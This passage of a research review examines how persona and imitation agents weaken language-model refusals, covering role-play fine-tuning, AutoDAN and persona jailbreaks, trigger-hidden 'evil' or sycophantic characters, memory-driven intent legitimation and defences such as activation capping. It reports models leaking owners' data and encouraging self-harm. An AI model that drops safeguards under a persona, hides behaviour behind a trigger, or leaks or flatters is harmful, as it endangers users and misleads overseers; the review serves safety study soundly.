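All three models refused fewer plain requests after role-play training, but only LLaMA became easier to jailbreak. It did worst against AutoDAN, an automated attack that searches for natural-sounding jailbreak prompts, where its refusals fell from 100% to 29.9%. Qwen and Gemma became slightly harder to jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues think this is because role-play training made the models worse at reading requests hidden in ciphers or computer code, and a model can't comply with a request it can't decode. With a form of fine-tuning that alters fewer parameters, LLaMA and Gemma each lost about five points of jailbreak resistance and Qwen gained about seven. The study is therefore good evidence that role-play training makes models refuse fewer plain requests, but much weaker evidence that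 it makes them easier to jailbreak.

Even the first finding may overstate the danger. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each response explicitly rejected the request, and counted everything else, including a joke, a boast or a change of subject, as a failure to refuse. In one example, a user asked a model trained with an alternative method to play Stephen Hawking about making ammunition. The model replied that as a physicist it knew nothing about firearms, and added that making some weapons is illegal. Zhao and colleagues discuss this response among the failures, though it looks like a reasonable in-character refusal.

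In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, counting a response as harmful only if it gave the user something to act on, such as working code or step-by-step instructions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to have one of three bad characters: evil, sycophantic (flattering the user and agreeing with everything) or hallucinating (confidently making things up). The training data paired ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance with answers GPT-5 had written in the chosen character.

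The researchers then tried 100 malicious instructions, each framed to appeal to the character. Before training, the two models complied with 0% to 1% of them. After training, they complied with 76% and 81% as the evil character, 72% and 81% as the hallucinating one, and 56% and 45% as the sycophantic one. The models' general knowledge was almost unaffected, so the training hadn't simply degraded them.

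The sycophantic result is probably the most relevant to imitations of real people. Few real people are evil, but many are eager to please, and in this experiment that trait alone undid about half of the refusals. Su and colleagues argue that the model learns a general disposition from its training examples and applies it to new requests. If so, a model trained on an agreeable person's messages could become agreeable about everything. However, the training data was far more extreme than any real archive, since GPT-5 had instructions to make every answer servile. The experiment also didn't include a kind or neutral character, so it can't separate the effect of learning a bad character from the effect of learning any character at all.

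Su and colleagues also found that a trained character can stay hidden. They made versions of the models that showed the bad character only when the prompt contained a particular word or phrase. These versions refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests without the trigger, but attacks succeeded between 44% and 95% of the time when it was present. A builder who tested them only without the trigger would have judged them safe.

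### Whether harmless messages weaken refusals

Fine-tuning a model on someone's private messages may make it less likely to refuse a harmful request, such as one for malware, even if the messages are mostly about everyday things like lunch and birthdays. One reason is that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the kind of text in its training examples and less likely to produce alternatives. People rarely send their friends formal refusals, so after tens of thousands of examples in which every message gets a quick, informal reply, the model may have become less likely to start a refusal at all.

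A diagnostic that Zhao and colleagues built points in the same direction. They took each example in a character's training data and compared two probabilities. The first is how likely the original model is to give that response when the prompt contains only a description of the character. The second is how likely it is to do so when the prompt also tells it to be disrespectful and to ignore moral and legal limits. They flagged the example as a risk to safety if

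P(response | character + unsafe instructions) > P(response | character)

The test flags a response if it resembles what an unrestrained model would write, even if the content is harmless. It flagged about 41% of the examples for Gaston and almost 20% for Hawking. A real archive full of teasing, swearing and one-word answers might score quite badly, even if nobody in it asks for anything dangerous.

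Fine-tuning on ordinary data can have a similar effect, even when the data contains no character to imitate. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers, led it to produce threats and sexual insults that the original model hadn't. The fine-tuned model still refused most harmful requests, so counting only refusals would have missed much of the change.

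No published study appears to have measured how often a model refuses harmful requests before and after training on a real person's messages. Anyone who has already fine-tuned an open model on a volunteer's archive could do this with little extra work by running the same harmful requests on the original and fine-tuned models. A third version, trained on an equal number of messages from many different people, would be a useful comparison. If its refusals fell as much as those of the volunteer's model, then informal text, rather than imitation of one person, would be the cause. Until someone runs the test, the claim that training on harmless messages weakens refusals is a plausible extension of the results for fictional characters.

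### What memories and profiles add

Assistants that remember their users provide the closest evidence of how personal material might affect refusals by imitation agents built with prompting or retrieval. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, tested five models with five memory systems each. They filled the memories with harmless conversations from ten fictional users about topics such as hobbies, work and family, then made the same harmful requests with and without the memories.

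Attack success rates went up in all 25 combinations. The smallest relative increase was 15.8%, on GPT-4o-mini (from 23.13% to 26.79%), and the largest was 243.7%, on DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 9.00% to 30.93%). The requests contained no jailbreak, and nobody had tampered with the memories.

Some of these systems can also store a profile of the user, with fields for personality and other traits. Adding the profile to the memories raised attack success further, by what the paper describes as approximately 7%. The underlying figures, all for GPT-4o-mini, show that this means percentage points, and that it is rounded up:

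| Memory system | Memories only | Memories and profile | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDAgent | 28.05% | 33.64% | 5.6 | 19.9% |
| MemOS | 28.73% | 35.38% | 6.7 | 23.1% |

The profile made harmful answers about a fifth more common than they were with memories alone. With no personal information, the rate was 23.13%, so memories and profile together raised it by about half. The largest increases from the profile were for self-harm and medical requests.

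Guo, Guo and colleagues call the cause "intent legitimation", meaning that innocent information about the user leads the model to interpret a harmful request as innocent. In one of their examples, the user asks how to alter a pottery kiln so that it can melt identifying marks off metal. The assistant refuses when it has no memories of the user, but when it has memories of the user's hiking and camping trips, it treats the question as a craft project and helps. The effect was strongest when the memories and the request shared a theme, such as money worries and financial crime. The researchers also found that, in one small model, Qwen3-8B, adding memories made the internal activity for harmful requests more similar to that for harmless ones.

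All of this evidence concerns what the model knows about the person *asking*. An imitation agent's personal material is mainly about the person being imitated, who may not be the one asking. If a stranger asks a chemist's digital twin about explosives, the chemist's career is no evidence that the stranger means well. A model that distinguished between the two people would have no reason to be less cautious, and we could not use the figures above to estimate how often it complied.

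In some uses, though, people talk to an agent that imitates them, as when someone has their own digital twin draft their messages. The agent then has the same kind of information about its user as the assistants in the experiment had. An archive of private messages can also describe other people who talk to the agent, since they wrote much of it. A friend could therefore bring up old conversations about their own hobbies or troubles, which might make a harmful request look innocent.

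The amount of retrieved material may also matter. With LDAgent on GPT-4o-mini, attack success rose from 25.05% with one retrieved memory to 31.18% with ten, and MemOS showed a similar increase. The agent in the Personal Imitation Game retrieved 50 chunks of old messages for each reply. It would be rash to assume the trend continues that far, particularly because the material was about different people, but a tester could easily check by varying the number of chunks.

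Guo, Guo and colleagues distinguish intent legitimation from role-play jailbreaks. In a role-play jailbreak, an attacker writes a prompt that changes who the assistant is supposed to be. In the study, the assistant stays an assistant, and only its view of the user changes. An imitation agent shares features of both, because its builder has changed who it is supposed to be, but its memories are true and nobody wrote them as an attack. The general finding that truthful, harmless personal details in a prompt can weaken refusals carries over to imitation agents, but the size of the effect does not.

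### Most imitated people are not villains

An obvious objection is that this case relies heavily on imitations of bad people, most of them invented. Tang and colleagues trained on villains, Su and colleagues trained models to be evil or servile, and the sixfold rise in toxicity came from the persona "a terrible person". An agent imitating a survey respondent, a colleague or a grandmother has a different character to reproduce.

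*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) presents a method for playing immoral characters more faithfully, and the "fidelity-safety trade-off" it describes also concerns those characters. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models portray characters less faithfully the less moral the characters are, so the effect may have limits even for villains.

The effect is much smaller for decent characters in the studies that include them. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the model trained as the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, while the models trained as Stephen Hawking and a fictional Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%. Hawking is the only real person among the ten characters they studied closely. His model scored about 2.5 to 10 points lower than the original LLaMA, depending on the set of requests. The researchers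 also found that the training examples they had flagged as risky for Hawking sounded less like him than the others did, so for a character like him, a more faithful imitation seems to be a safer one.

Deshpande and colleagues found something similar in 2023. The model was less toxic when imitating "a good person" than with no persona, and its toxicity score was 0.13 as Nelson Mandela and 0.35 as Richard Nixon. They also had an older model rate how likely each persona was to be good or bad, and these ratings correlated with the toxicity of the imitation at 0.7. A model can rate famous people this way from what it has already learned, but it has no basis for rating a private individual until it is given the interview or the messages. The choice of material could therefore matter more for private people than for public figures.

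The objection weakens the case but doesn't refute it. Personas of businesspeople, who aren't villains, still answered four times as many requests for toxic content as the model did without a persona. Hawking's model still refused less than the original. Relying on a decent person's character to produce refusals is also difficult in practice, because the source material may hardly show that character. Few people have ever had to turn down a request for malware, and fewer still did it in a text message or an interview about their life, so a model that imitates them has to guess what they would have said.

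## The case that imitations can be made as safe as chatbots

Most of the evidence that personas weaken refusals comes from models that nobody had tried to protect against the effect. Chatbots became harder to jailbreak because developers worked on it for years, and similar work could make imitations harder to jailbreak too. In the formula for a product's attack success rate, d is the change caused by the persona. An imitation is as safe as a chatbot if its builder can reduce d to about zero and use an equally good filter. Several research groups have reported progress on reducing d, but it is less clear whether an agent protected this way would still sound like the person.

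### Safety training that survives a role

If role-play simply switched off a model's safety training, models ought to make excellent villains. *Too Good to be Bad* found that they make poor ones. The researchers took scenes from fiction and sorted the characters into four moral levels, with 200 at each: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon. Each model received a character profile and a scene, with an instruction to play the part as an expert actor would. Another model then listed everything that was out of character and rated each fault from 1 to 5 for severity. The score was

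score = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the severity ratings, M is the worst single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character with two faults, rated 3 and 2, in four turns of dialogue would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

The models averaged 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The gap between paragons and villains equals about one extra point of severity per character. Most of the drop is between the flawed characters and the egoists, so the difficulty starts with characters who are selfish but not evil. Models did worst at portraying manipulation and deceit, and often replaced a character's scheming with open aggression.

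*RoleCDE* (2026), a benchmark of dilemmas for role-playing agents, provides similar evidence. When a role's values conflicted with ordinary morality, the agents tended to choose the moral option, even when they had explicit instructions about the role. *RoleCDE* treats this tendency as a defect and offers fine-tuning that reduces it, so a builder who uses it to make an agent more faithful may also make the agent less safe.

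Both results suggest that some safety training persists during role-play, but neither measures refusals of harmful requests. A model that plays a schemer badly could still write working malware if a user asks the schemer for it. The results also provide little evidence about imitations of ordinary people, most of whom would presumably fall into the two upper levels, where the role and the safety training seldom conflict.

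Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave models a "Safety Monitor" persona and measured refusals on three sets of safety tests. On one of them, JailbreakBench, the refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9% with a long description of the monitor, and by about half as much with a very short one. So a persona can make a model safer than it is without one.

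But a safety monitor's job, unlike a dentist's, is to turn down bad requests. The result shows that models follow a persona's attitude to harm when the prompt spells it out, and an interview about someone's childhood and career rarely does that. A builder could add the monitor's instructions to the person's material, but the imitation might then sound less like the person. In the example that Hu and colleagues print, the model explains that its purpose is to "ensure a safe and ethical environment for all users", which would sound unnatural in an imitation of a grandmother.

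The study also found that two models further trained on the output of a reasoning model refused none of the harmful requests, whichever persona they had. The researchers think this training, which contained no safety examples, had removed the original models' tendency to refuse. Describing a more responsible character in the prompt won't make an agent built on such a model safer.

### Training a model to ignore the persona when it judges a request

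Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, start from a principle that fits imitation agents well. A persona may change how a model talks, but it shouldn't change whether the model helps with something harmful. For any harmful request q and persona p, they want

P(safe response | p, q) ≈ P(safe response | q)

which amounts to saying that d should be zero for every persona.

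Their training alternates between an attacker and a defender. The attacker keeps the persona descriptions that draw the most harmful answers, then alters and combines them to make new ones. The defending model trains on these attacks, and the cycle repeats. The personas were very effective against undefended models, raising the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 0% to 99% for one set of malicious instructions.

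In the defender's training, the model first responds to a harmful request with no persona, when it usually refuses. That behaviour becomes the target. The model then receives the same request with a persona attached, and the training penalises any departure from the target:

penalty = KL( π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q) )

Here π is the model's probabilities over possible responses, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, with zero meaning the two are identical. The training also includes pairs of safe and unsafe responses to teach the model to prefer the safe ones, and harmless instructions to stop it from refusing everything.

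Li and colleagues tested the result on personas that a different method had evolved to attack a different model. The table gives attack success rates averaged over seven sets of harmful requests.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| New method without the KL penalty | 9.9% | 7.2% |
| New method in full | 5.4% | 5.2% |

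The full method works best, but most of the improvement comes from the more conventional parts of the training, with only a small part from the penalty based on the principle. Developers could therefore probably get much of the benefit by adding persona attacks to the safety training they already do.

The defended models refused harmless requests somewhat more often, 9.1% of the time instead of 5.4% on Qwen and 17.9% instead of 12.8% on Llama. Role-play hardly suffered, with the score for staying consistent with a character falling from 2.83 to 2.82 on Qwen and from 2.69 to 2.63 on Llama.

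Those role-play scores come from harmless conversations, however, and the imitation is probably less faithful when the agent refuses a request. The training target is the model's response without a persona, which for most harmful requests is an assistant's polite apology. An agent imitating the foul-mouthed uncle would therefore sound like him until someone asked for something dangerous, then sound like a chatbot for one message. Many builders would accept this. It matters more if the agent is supposed to pass for the uncle, but even then the loss is small, because the agent gives itself away only when someone asks for something harmful, such as malware.

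### Training in a character who refuses

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, use role-play itself as the defence. They had a large model, Qwen3-Max, invent a kind and honest fictional character who is competent at almost everything. The model then answered 609 questions from personality and values questionnaires and refused 240 harmful requests, all in the character's voice. A smaller model trained on these answers might learn only how to fill in questionnaires, so the researchers also had Qwen3-Max rewrite the questions as everyday situations, such as meeting the neighbours after a move. They then fine-tuned six small models on the results.

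For comparison, they trained the same models on general conversations and ordinary refusals of the same harmful requests. They also tried an attack that forces the reply to begin with words of agreement, which defeats models whose safety depends on starting with an apology. The figures below are average attack success rates, with ordinary refusal training first and the safe character second.

| Model | Standard tests | Forced opening |
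|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 7.7% → 1.8% | 65.1% → 23.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15.3% → 8.7% | 42.6% → 16.5% |
| LRC-4B | 22.2% → 18.8% | 12.7% → 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1% → 14.4% | 41.3% → 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20.6% → 21.9% | 17.2% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.9% → 3.5% | 6.7% → 1.9% |

The first four are "base" models, which haven't been trained as chat assistants, and the safe character helped most of them a good deal. The last two are finished chat models, the more usual starting point for an imitation. Ordinary refusal training did better than the safe character on both in the standard tests. Under the forced opening, the safe character left Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more vulnerable than before any extra training (22.5%).

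Models with the safe character usually refused fewer harmless requests that merely sound risky. With that character, Llama fully answered 54% of these requests, compared with 30% after ordinary refusal training. It still did not fully answer the other 46%, which is a lot for a model meant to behave like a sensible person.

In one of the smaller experiments, which bears most directly on imitations, Pang and colleagues put the description of the safe character in LRC-4B's prompt instead of training the model to adopt the character. This reduced attack success only from 37.2% to 33.0%, while training reduced it to 18.8%. Since even a description written with safety in mind helped so little, an interview with a decent person can't be counted on to do better when used as a prompt, at least on a model this small.

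It is also unclear what happens when a model given a safe character by this method has to imitate somebody else. The nearest evidence is a set of role-play jailbreaks among the standard tests, which succeeded against Llama 13.7% of the time with the safe character and 30.1% with ordinary refusal training. But those jailbreaks last for one request, while an imitation's persona stays in place throughout. That persona might displace the safe character just as it displaces the assistant.

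### Refusals in the person's own voice

If an agent could refuse harmful requests as the real person would, its builder wouldn't have to choose between fidelity and safety. In *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to produce such refusals without retraining the model, so their method also works on closed models.

An attacking model writes harmful requests tailored to the character, and the role-playing agent answers them. A judge checks each answer for safety and for consistency with the character. When an answer fails either check, another model works out why and adds to a store of advice with three layers: general safety rules, guidance on how this character would decline, and examples of answers that passed both checks. In later conversations, the agent retrieves the relevant advice and adds it to its prompt. When an attack fails, the attacking model revises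 its approach, so both sides improve. The researchers define success as safety multiplied by consistency, so a safe answer in the wrong voice scores low.

The tests covered ten characters from RoleBench, including Stephen Hawking. With the method, Kimi-K2, a large Chinese model, refused 78.3% of jailbreaks that hide the request in a cipher or computer code, up from 62.5%, and its role-play score rose from 24.6 to 35.4. GPT-5.2's role-play score rose from 23.4 to 35.6, but its refusals of plain harmful requests barely changed because it already refused 97.2% of them without the method.

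This is the best evidence so far that safety and fidelity can improve together. The role-play gains may overstate the method's benefit, though, because the agent also practised on ordinary role-play questions with reference answers, and some of what it stored would raise its score whether or not its refusals sounded in character. The two jailbreaks disguise the wording of a request and don't exploit the character, so they provide little evidence of how the agent would respond to an attacker who asks its imitation of Hawking for something Hawking might know.

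Builders who fine-tune also have the option of a modified form of role-play training. Zhao and colleagues measured how role-play training weakens refusals and proposed a version designed to weaken them less. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, three small models trained this way refused 84% to 95% of plain harmful requests, but only 22% to 60% of the disguised ones.

The middle layer of advice is the hardest to follow when imitating a private individual, because the source material may never show how they refuse a request. Ideally, the person would tell the builder how they would turn down a friend who asked for help with a fraud, which would take a few minutes of a two-hour interview.

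### Holding the model near its assistant character

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from research programmes including the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a way to intervene inside three open-weight models. The researchers recorded each model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it writes, while it played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and while it answered as the usual assistant. Subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the usual assistant gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows roughly how closely its behaviour matches the usual assistant's.

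The team then set a minimum for that position, a technique they call activation capping. If h is the model's activation, v the direction of the axis (with length one) and τ the minimum, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. If it is 3 and the minimum is 5, the rule adds 2 units in the assistant's direction. If it is already 6, the rule adds nothing.

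For the test, Lu and colleagues used persona jailbreaks from the 2023 study by Shah and colleagues, which succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time on the three models. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B without lowering scores for mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions or emotional intelligence. That is impressive for a method that requires no retraining, but because the attacks succeeded so often initially, roughly a quarter to a third would still work.

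Capping may also help when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. The models drifted away from the assistant end in long conversations about emotional troubles, and in one simulated exchange Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the conversation with capping, the model identified the distress and suggested contacting other people. An imitation of a dead relative would have many conversations about emotional troubles.

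An imitation is supposed to leave the assistant end of the axis, but the minimum sits at about the normal assistant's typical position, so it would probably pull on the imitation even when no one was attacking it. In one example the capped model still accepted its role as a crooked information broker, and steered users towards legal alternatives. The researchers didn't score how well capped models play their parts, so the loss of fidelity is unknown. Some of that loss might not make the model any safer, because an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon gave many harmful answers. For an imitation of a kind person, a lower minimum set at that person's own usual position might work better.

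The right setting for the cap also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the axis in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. Its direction in Spanish was close to the English one (a similarity of 0.911, where 1 is identical), but in Swahili it was quite different (0.378). In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary assistant behaviour fell below the minimum set for English. The English cap would therefore interfere with a Swahili conversation even if the model wasn't imitating anyone, and anyone using it to imitate a Swahili speaker would have to recalibrate the cap.

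Only someone with access to the model's internals can use capping. That includes developers and anyone running an open-weight model, but not a builder who uses a closed model through the developer's servers.

### Filters that disregard the persona

An output filter avoids much of the conflict with fidelity because it doesn't change the model. Instructions for making a weapon are also equally recognisable in a professor's prose and a teenager's slang.

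In the earlier example, a filter that stops 90% of successful attacks cut the attack success rate against a chatbot from 8% to 0.8%. If a persona raised the model's rate to 12%, the same filter would cut it to 1.2%. Attacks on the imitation would still succeed 50% more often, but the gap would shrink from 4 percentage points to 0.4. For many purposes the two would count as equally safe, provided the filter works as well on the persona's replies as on the chatbot's.

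Li and colleagues tested a crude check in which a language model evaluates safety itself, with no retraining. It lowered the success rate of their persona attacks from 60.1% to 21.7% on Qwen and from 30.2% to about 8% on Llama. Commercial classifiers, which are far more developed, should do better.

Filters do make an imitation less faithful when the person's normal speech resembles what the filter is meant to block. A filter for insults would block much of what the blunt uncle says, but a filter for dangerous instructions would rarely block anything he says. When a filter blocks a response, the builder can have the model try again and decline in the person's voice, instead of showing the user a standard notice.

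### What developers and the law allow

The large developers have set written limits on how far business customers may change their models' character. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets businesses give Claude another name and personality, but they can't use the persona to make it abandon its principles. Claude must also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, lets developers set a persona but places certain safety rules above anything a developer or user asks for.

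Both companies therefore already want d to be zero for harmful requests, but their documents describe intended behaviour, and the test results show how far models fall short of it. The rule against denying being an AI would also limit an imitation. If a participant in the Personal Imitation Game had sincerely asked the supposed friend whether he was an AI, a Claude model following its constitution would have had to break character.

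Consent is a separate protection, and a dispute about images in July 2026 showed that public pressure can enforce it quickly. Meta's image generator, Muse, let people create pictures by naming a public Instagram account. The talent agency CAA objected that nobody should use a person's name, image, likeness, voice or creative work without "clear, documented consent" (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). Two days later, Meta withdrew the feature after protests that also involved the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (Lindsay, 2026, *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*). The company said the feature had "missed the mark" (AdNews, 2026, *Meta muzzles Muse*).

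American law gives less certain protection, particularly against imitation in text. The United States had no general federal law on digital replicas at the end of 2025. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over replicas of a person's voice or visual likeness. Some states already have laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their name and image, and California restricts contracts that let a studio replace a performer with a replica. Rules about voices and faces may not cover an agent that only imitates someone's writing, though fraud, defamation and privacy law might.

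Consent rules can stop someone from building an imitation or let the imitated person have it taken down, but they don't make the agent harder to jailbreak. Even if a person consents to having a digital twin, strangers could still get it to write phishing emails.

### Whether the defences would work on real imitations

Critics can point out that researchers tested these defences mostly on invented characters and fairly small open models. Li and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Pang and colleagues used models with between 2 and 8 billion. Only Liao and colleagues used large commercial models, and theirs is also the only defence study with a named real person among its characters. None of these researchers tested an agent built from a private individual's interview or messages.

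The size of the models may matter less than it seems. Bigger models often follow complicated instructions better, which ought to help with in-character refusals, and GPT-5.2 refused nearly all plain harmful requests without any added defence. A more serious gap is that the attack personas in these experiments are short descriptions, whereas the agent in the Personal Imitation Game had a long archive of old messages in its prompt. Training a model to disregard a paragraph about a villain may not carry over to years of somebody's real conversations, which contain no obvious sign of an attack.

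A convincing test would give an agent like that one the same harmful requests with and without each defence. The imitated person's friends could then read the refusals and judge whether he would have worded them that way. Checking safety alone would not be enough, because a builder can make any imitation perfectly safe by having it refuse everything.

The other objection, that a builder can leave the defences out, depends on who controls them. If Anthropic or OpenAI trained its models to judge requests the same way under every persona, any imitation made by prompting those models would get the protection automatically. Builders who run an open-weight model would have to add and maintain most defences themselves.

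Builders can leave these defences out without bad intent. A small company selling digital twins hears from customers when a twin sounds wrong, but may never learn that a stranger jailbroke it. Capping and repeated rounds of simulated attacks also take time and expertise that a hobbyist with a chat archive doesn't have. The realistic choice for such builders is a closed model with its developer's safeguards switched on, plus a few lines in the prompt about how the person says no. Defences that rely on the builder's cooperation won't stop someone who builds an imitation for fraud.

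## What harmful content they can produce, and why a borrowed identity changes it

The three views so far rest on the assumption that harmful content is something a model should refuse and an attacker has to extract. According to a fourth view, this assumption makes jailbreaking a poor guide to the risk from imitation agents, because some content is harmful only when it seems to come from a particular person.

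Suppose a man's digital twin texts his mother that he has lost his wallet and needs £200 by tonight. A chatbot would generally write this message if asked, and people have honest reasons to ask for one like it. The message does harm only because the mother believes her son sent it.

*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *target*, whom a system imitates, from the *interactor*, who talks to it, the *spectator*, who only watches or reads, and the *operator*, who builds or runs it. In an ordinary jailbreak, the interactor is the attacker and it hardly matters who the target is. In the lost-wallet fraud, the operator is the attacker, the interactor is the victim, and the fraud depends on the target's name. The paper doesn't draw this contrast, but it follows from the terms.

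Olteanu and colleagues argue that concerns about deception, impersonation and consent are greater when a system imitates a recognisable person, such as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, than when it imitates a generic AI researcher. They also expect a copied voice to carry more risk than written answers to a fixed set of questions. Poor imitations can misrepresent their targets, but good ones raise other problems, especially if the target has little control over them. Fidelity and safety may therefore be hard to improve together. For example, an agent that copies a son's voice perfectly is better equipped to defraud his mother, even if it refuses to write malware. The paper is a conceptual framework without experiments, so it gives reasons to expect these harms but doesn't measure how common they are.

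### Sorting the content

A rough test of whether harm depends on the borrowed identity is to imagine that the reader knows a chatbot wrote the text and that it speaks for nobody. Malware instructions would be just as harmful, but the message about the wallet would be harmless. The first three rows of the table list content that is harmful whoever says it, and the other five list identity harms.

| Content | Who suffers | Could a general chatbot produce it? | Must anyone defeat a safeguard? |
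|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | The people the user attacks | Yes | Usually |
| Hate speech | The group it describes | Yes | Usually, though a persona may be enough |
| Encouragement of self-harm | The user | Yes | Not always |
| Requests for money in a relative's voice | Whoever pays, and the target | The words, but not the personal details | Rarely |
| False statements by a politician | The politician and voters | Yes | Often not |
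| Sexual role-play as a real person | The target | Yes, for famous people | Depends on the product |
| Disclosure of private facts | The target and the target's contacts | Only if it has the data | No |
| Harassment in someone's name | The recipient and the target | Yes, but less convincingly | Sometimes |

### Content that is harmful whoever says it

Working instructions for malware do the same damage whether they come from ChatGPT or from the digital twin of a retired dentist. In both cases, the user normally has to get past the model's refusals, unless the builder has removed them. If the dentist couldn't program, a twin that writes malware is also an inaccurate imitation. Olteanu and colleagues leave open the question of how to stop an imitation from having knowledge that its target lacks. Solving this would make most imitations both safer and more faithful.

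Hate speech insults the group it describes whatever name it appears under, but the speaker's identity still matters somewhat. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that whether an utterance counts as harm or protected expression depends on who is speaking and to whom. When an agent imitating a real person makes a racist remark, it also damages that person's reputation.

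Chatbots don't seem to have to imitate a real person to encourage self-harm. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, alleging that its chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. In *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, Dupré (2026) describes another lawsuit, which accuses ChatGPT of feeding a woman's religious delusions before her suicide. These are allegations, and Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour on Character.AI, which has since added safety measures. As reported, neither case involved an attacker getting round a safeguard.

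A trusted identity could still make such encouragement more dangerous. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI clones of personalities, acknowledges that a faithful clone of a dead person is "optimized to be hard to disbelieve", which may not be good for someone in mourning. If such a clone gave harmful advice, a grieving daughter might take it more seriously than the same advice from a chatbot.

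### Fraud, exposure and abuse in someone's name

A request for money sent in someone else's name harms both that person and whoever pays. Olteanu and colleagues cite a family who talked to a system imitating a loved one's voice and believed that the person had been in an accident. Written imitations can fool relatives too, as they did in *IMPersona*. A general chatbot can write a plea for money from a son to his mother, but an agent built from the son's messages might also know what he calls her and that he is in Lisbon this week. A fraudster who builds such an agent doesn't need to jailbreak it. Wellyanto and colleagues consider unauthorised impersonators like this a more pressing concern than the problems of twins that people agree to.

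Cloned voices lead to much the same harms. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from synthetic voices, covers phone scams, false attribution, fake sexual recordings, harassment and defamation.

Sexual role-play as a real person harms that person, who may never find out about it. If the character were invented, the role-play would wrong nobody outside the conversation. General chatbots don't always refuse to role-play as real people in this way. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse sexted while playing real people.

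Harassment may hurt more when it seems to come from a friend or colleague, and the person being imitated gets the blame. *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models using invented personas, and the results suggest that safeguards are weaker against ordinary insults than against sexual or racial harassment.

Disclosure of private facts fits the classification least well, because the harm depends more on whose information the agent holds than on whom it imitates. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) studied 10,659 AI agents that posted on Moltbook, a social network for agents, in its first week. These were general assistants that had not been designed to imitate their owners but had come to resemble them, apparently through everyday use. Without any attacker, 34.6% of them revealed sensitive information about their owners, ranging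 from details of their work to their health and finances. The likelihood of disclosure was 1.32 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of resemblance. This link is small, so access to personal information probably matters much more than how closely an agent resembles its owner.

A general assistant with a memory can leak in the same way. In a demonstration in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Gemini's emails revealed 71% of the tested personal details at least once, including health problems and immigration status, although the conversations behind those emails hadn't mentioned them.

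An imitation built from private messages can also expose the people who wrote to the person it imitates. Wellyanto and colleagues apply the principle of contextual integrity, under which someone who shares a secret in a private chat has not agreed to its use elsewhere. For example, a friend who told the son about a divorce can't control whether the son's digital twin reveals it to a stranger.

### False statements by politicians

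An imitation can misrepresent a politician without anyone intending it. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, tried to predict how 710 members voted on 47 important questions in 2024. They gave four ordinary open-weight models anonymised speeches from the debate and a description of each member, which was either a short list of facts such as name, country and party or a summary of the member's Wikipedia article. In one version, the models wrote out their reasoning before voting.

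The best combination scored 0.793 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.666 for always guessing the most common vote. But some explanations used real details of a politician's life to argue plausibly for a position the politician hadn't taken in the vote. Kreutner and colleagues describe this as an ethical problem they came across during the project, not as a measured result. Asking for an explanation improved the predictions of three of the four models, so a builder would have good reason to keep the feature that produced these arguments.

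None of this required a jailbreak, and models have no reason to refuse to predict a vote. But if someone published one of these explanations as a quotation, it would mislead voters about what the politician believes, and the true biographical details would make the false quotation harder to dismiss.

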